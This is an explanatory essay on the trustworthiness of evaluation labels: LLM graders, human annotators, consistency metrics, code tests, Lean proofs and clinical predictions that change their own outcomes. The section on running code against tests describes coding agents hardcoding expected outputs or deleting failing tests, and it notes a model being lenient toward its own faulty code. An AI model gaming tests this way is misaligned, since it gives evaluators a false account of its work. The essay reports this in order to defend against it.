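The fact that people also interpret what they see gives no reason to think that an independent checker repeats the grader's particular mistakes. Romanchuk and Bondar say that all access to facts is indirect, but that would count against every label. As a remedy, they propose that software record which components observe the world and which only generate statements. A benchmark can likewise record whether a person made each label without seeing a model's output.

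### Single verdicts and small groups

The circularity argument is stronger for single verdicts. In the 1,000 answers above, the grader passed 700, of which 160 were wrong. Calibration shows that a passed answer has a 77% chance of being right and a failed one a 20% chance. This helps to decide which answers to check, but it doesn't show which of the 700 are wrong. One of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples is a model that diagnoses pneumonia and recommends an antibiotic. Even a perfect measurement of how often such diagnoses are right would not establish whether a particular patient has pneumonia.

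Improving a single label requires new evidence about that item. For each label, the JABER method of Yang and colleagues chooses whether to accept it, have someone inspect it, get a fresh label or send it to an arbiter. In a trial on FEVER, a collection of factual claims, JABER made no labelling errors. It cost 3% less than a version that tracked bias and correctness separately, and 17% less than one that planned only one step ahead. To choose well, it needs information on how strongly a shared bias affects each kind of check.

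A correct average can also hide a poor result in one part of a test. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 485 items. The judge passed the paper's overall thresholds for usefulness and for not inventing preferences between identical answers. But under the stricter of two prompts, it matched the benchmark's preferred answer on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions.

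A correction for the whole test would not fix the scores for that part, because the average gap mixes items the judge grades well with items it grades badly. Each part needs its own random sample of human labels. If evaluators spread 400 labels evenly over ten subjects, each subject gets 40, and for a true rate near 60%, the estimate from human labels alone has a standard error of almost 8 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with a grader like the one in the example, would reduce it to about 6.5.

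## What can serve as ground truth when models outperform human annotators?

Nearly all the remedies so far rely on people labelling some items without a model's help. This works less well once the model is more accurate than the annotators. On a task with two possible answers, the annotators are then wrong in most of the cases where they and the model disagree, but the test counts those cases as the model's errors.

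Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time on such a task, and their errors are independent of the models'. Measured against their labels, models with true accuracies of 90% and 95% would score 78% and 81.5%, and a perfect model would score 85%. The ranking is correct, but the gap between the first two shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. The ranking can also be wrong if a model shares the annotators' mistakes. A model that is right 88% of the time, and makes three quarters of its errors on items the annotators also got wrong, would score 91%, higher than the perfect model. This can happen even when the labels are produced independently of the models, because language models learn from human writing and can pick up the same misconceptions.

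### The case against human agreement

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human labels are too unreliable a standard for model graders. They cite annotator agreement rates of only 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two collections of judgements on chatbot answers. If every comparison has one right answer and annotators err independently, two equally accurate annotators who agree 66% of the time are each right about 78% of the time, so a perfect grader would match either of them on only about 78% of the items.

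A majority vote of several annotators reduces this kind of random error but does not remove mistakes that people share. Feng's team lists two of these: readers overlook subtle errors in long answers, and they favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. Specialists also disagree with one another, as the panel that regraded the knee X-rays did.

Chehbouni and colleagues add that researchers often haven't settled what the human labels measure. Annotators for SummEval, a common reference for validating model graders, rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later studies gave model graders other definitions of fluency, or none. They had the graders score one summary at a time or compare two, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. A high correlation between these scores and the human ones doesn't show that either measures fluency.

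Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The students' two verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model.

That comparison is unfair to the students. The team gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so two students with firm but different preferences counted as inconsistent, whereas Gemini judged both orders. The experiment therefore measures disagreement between people and doesn't show that an individual student is less consistent than Gemini.

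The case against human labels is strongest for questions with a right answer that people often miss. When people disagree because they want different things, there may be no better answer for a model to find, and an evaluator who wants to know which answers users prefer still has to ask them.

### Judging the judge without human labels

As an alternative, Feng and colleagues propose SAGE, which scores a grader only on whether its verdicts fit together. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The grader compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question, in both orders, and may call a tie. SAGE then calculates two figures:

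- The share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order of the answers.
- The smallest number of verdicts one would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking. If a grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts has to change.

A full run takes 19,500 judgements and costs less than $7. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easier version and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the harder one, where every grader was much less consistent. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but in its results the figure for GPT-5-Chat is 43.6%.

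If the answers have a true ranking, a grader whose verdicts contradict each other must have made some mistakes. The minimum number of mistakes is the fewest verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, this was 4.1 of 30 verdicts per question, so at least about 14% were wrong.

There is no matching upper limit. A grader that always chooses the longer answer gets a perfect score on both measures, even if the longer answer is worse every time. A grader that always prefers its own answers to another model's can be just as consistent. SAGE therefore can't detect self-preference, or any other bias that a grader applies consistently. A better score also doesn't necessarily mean that a grader has become more accurate. When graders first wrote a list of criteria for each question and then applied it to every pair, order-dependent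 verdicts fell by 16.1%, but a fixed list of bad criteria would also make a grader more consistent.

Feng and colleagues respond that consistency tracks accuracy in practice. Across 13 models, the share of order-dependent verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar and 0.89 with those on RewardBench 2. This is useful for ruling out bad graders. But the 13 models range from small and old to leading ones, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is little help in judging which of two good graders is more accurate. The evidence also depends on LLMBar's human labels, so SAGE doesn't remove the need for them.

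The model that writes the answers may also influence the results. The two most consistent graders on the harder questions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Flash had written all the answers. The team repeated the test with answers from a Qwen model, and the scores hardly changed. However, they report this for only one grader, whose scores match those of the small Qwen3-4B, so the repeat test doesn't rule out an advantage for Gemini.

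### Running code against tests

Some labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Geneticists can get such labels from laboratory assays. Evaluators of code can get them by running a program and comparing its outputs with the expected ones, though somebody still has to choose the inputs and work out what the outputs should be.

Weak tests pass faulty programs, just as hurried reviewers miss a model's mistakes. Suppose model A solves 70% of the tasks and model B solves 72%, and the tests never fail a correct program. If 20% of A's faulty programs pass but only 5% of B's do, A scores 76% and B scores 73.4%.

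This could happen, for example, if A, or a related model, wrote the tests. A programmer who forgets that a list can be empty will probably not test the program on an empty list. A model may also misread the task and write a wrong expected output, so that the test fails correct programs and passes those that share the misreading. The label is then circular even though it comes from running the program.

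GPT-5's leniency towards its own faulty programs on LiveCodeBench makes this risk plausible. GPT-5 was reading code rather than writing tests, but a model that can't detect a bug in its own program is unlikely to write a test for it.

Coding agents, which can run commands and edit files, can pass tests without doing the task. An agent that can read the tests can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and one that can edit the tests can delete those it fails. Adding more visible tests does little to prevent this. Evaluators can instead keep the scoring tests hidden and restore the original test files before running them.

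Evaluators can also measure how weak the tests are. They can plant bugs in correct programs and count how many the tests miss, although planted bugs may be easier to catch than those a model produces. They can also have programmers review a random sample of the programs that passed. If 20 of 200 are faulty, then about 10% of all passing programs are faulty, with a standard error of about two percentage points. As with a model grader's error rates, evaluators should measure this rate separately for each model.

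### Computer-checked proof

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone chose, a proof covers every case. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof compiles, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, in part to repair proofs and correct statements.

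About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. A sign error that breaks an argument would normally stop the Lean version from compiling.

Lean does not check that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no valid proof of it exists.

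Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof still compiles. For example, if a faulty definition describes objects that can't exist, one can prove anything about all of them.

A reader can check a short statement directly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library determine what its statement means. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

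That reasoning has some merit, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that is too broad would only make the list too long, and the weaker theorem would still be provable. The proof is therefore good evidence against the first kind of mistake but no evidence against the second.

The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) for which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who counted every paper with Lean code as a solved problem would credit the model with those 38 too.

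Someone also has to be able to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

Circularity returns if a model translates the theorem into Lean and the same model, or a similar one, confirms that the translation is faithful. A mathematician who hasn't seen the model's explanation should therefore read the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and even less when the definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check.

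### Outcomes that a prediction changes

Later events can also provide labels. Whether a patient dies within 90 days doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement. But other outcomes rest on definitions that specialists agree on and sometimes revise. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that doctors redefined sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

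A bigger difficulty is that the model's predictions can change the outcomes once a hospital uses it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this performative prediction. If an alarm warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors prevent it by treating the patient, the record shows a false alarm.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model raises 200 alarms and catches 80 of the 100. Doctors respond to the alarms and prevent half of those 80 cases.

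| | Without a response to the alarms | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, patient deteriorates | 80 | 40 |
| Alarm, patient does not | 120 | 160 |
| No alarm, patient deteriorates | 20 | 20 |
| No alarm, patient does not | 780 | 780 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that prove right | 40% | 20% |

The model is exactly as good as before and has helped 40 people, but half of its correct alarms now count as false.

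Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with the records of a published hospital model. They assumed that some flagged patients would receive a treatment they had not had, and that it would prevent some of the bad outcomes. As the share of flagged patients treated and the share of bad outcomes prevented rose towards 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. The AUROC fell below 0.5 because most of the remaining bad outcomes were in patients with low risk scores. Real treatments rarely work that well, so 0.24 is an extreme case rather than a forecast.

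An alert can also stop anyone from learning the outcome. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models on Stanford records to predict the results of three common laboratory tests. They then simulated an alert advising doctors not to order a test whose result was predictable. If doctors comply, the results that the model predicts most confidently are never recorded, and only the harder cases remain. The observed AUROC was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to abandon a tool that was working.

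There is less evidence from hospitals. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of tools in use, found that 66% of the studies done after a rollout didn't report the tool's accuracy in practice. Of three that did, one found an improvement and two found marked declines. Successful treatment, a change in patients, or a model that had become worse could explain those declines, and accuracy figures alone can't separate these causes.

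The altered outcomes do more damage when developers train on them. I.M. Matters (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Models can also spoil each other's data. When a hospital used a kidney injury model first, a mortality model created afterwards lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes the same risk for a Scottish score, because family doctors could already see an earlier version and act on it.

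### Predictions that make themselves true

If doctors respond to a bad prognosis by withholding treatment, the model looks more accurate than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They go without ECMO and die, and the next version of the model, trained on those deaths, predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

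van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a good AUROC can accompany such harm. Their setting is simple: there are two kinds of patient, and until now doctors treated either everyone or no one. Suppose the treatment helps both kinds, and doctors begin to reserve it for the kind with the better prognosis. The AUROC then stays the same or rises. If everyone received the treatment before, the new policy harms the patients who lose it. If no one did, the policy helps those who gain it, and the AUROC rises in that case too.

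A hospital that watches only the AUROC could therefore keep a harmful model and drop a useful one.

### Silent alarms and random withholding

A hospital can avoid the loop by running the model silently, so that it calculates each patient's risk but staff don't see the result. The SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts did this on a large scale. According to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, all 45 wards started with masked alerts, and the researchers then made the alerts visible in five more wards every two months. According to the trial's statistical analysis plan, masked alerts still run in the background of the medical record system.

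The trial mainly tests whether the alerts reduce deaths, but its masked periods also yield outcomes that no alert could have changed. These outcomes still don't show what would happen without treatment. Doctors who notice the same warning signs will treat the patient anyway, and if the treatment works, the silent alert is again counted as a false alarm. In SCREEN, a sepsis awareness campaign reached all the participating hospitals at the start, so care may have changed in the masked wards too.

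Silent running has to stop once the hospital wants to use the model. Corbin and colleagues propose that the system then withhold a random share of the alerts. If 4,000 laboratory orders would trigger an alert and the system withholds 5% of the alerts, doctors order those 200 tests as usual. The evaluators count each of the 200 results 20 times, as design-based supervised learning does with expert checks. In the simulation, this recovered the true AUROC. The estimate becomes less precise as the withheld share shrinks, because each result then counts for more.

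Withholding this alert subjects a patient to an unnecessary blood test, but a patient could die if a warning of deterioration is withheld. Ansari, Baur and Admon object that withholding such warnings becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the model as part of normal care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that assign whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. These trials measure whether patients do better, which matters most, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

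Ansari's team instead estimates how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adds them back:

true share of correct alarms = observed share + prevented cases / number of alarms

In the example with 1,000 patients, this gives 20% + 40/200 = 40%, which is correct. In simulations with a million patients, such estimates closely matched the model's true sensitivity, specificity and share of alarms that were correct.

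The method depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed that treatment had prevented only 20 cases, the corrected share would be 30%. Estimating the effect from ordinary records is risky, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which can make a good treatment look useless. No check on the same records can rule out this bias, so the best estimate comes from a randomised trial of the treatment.
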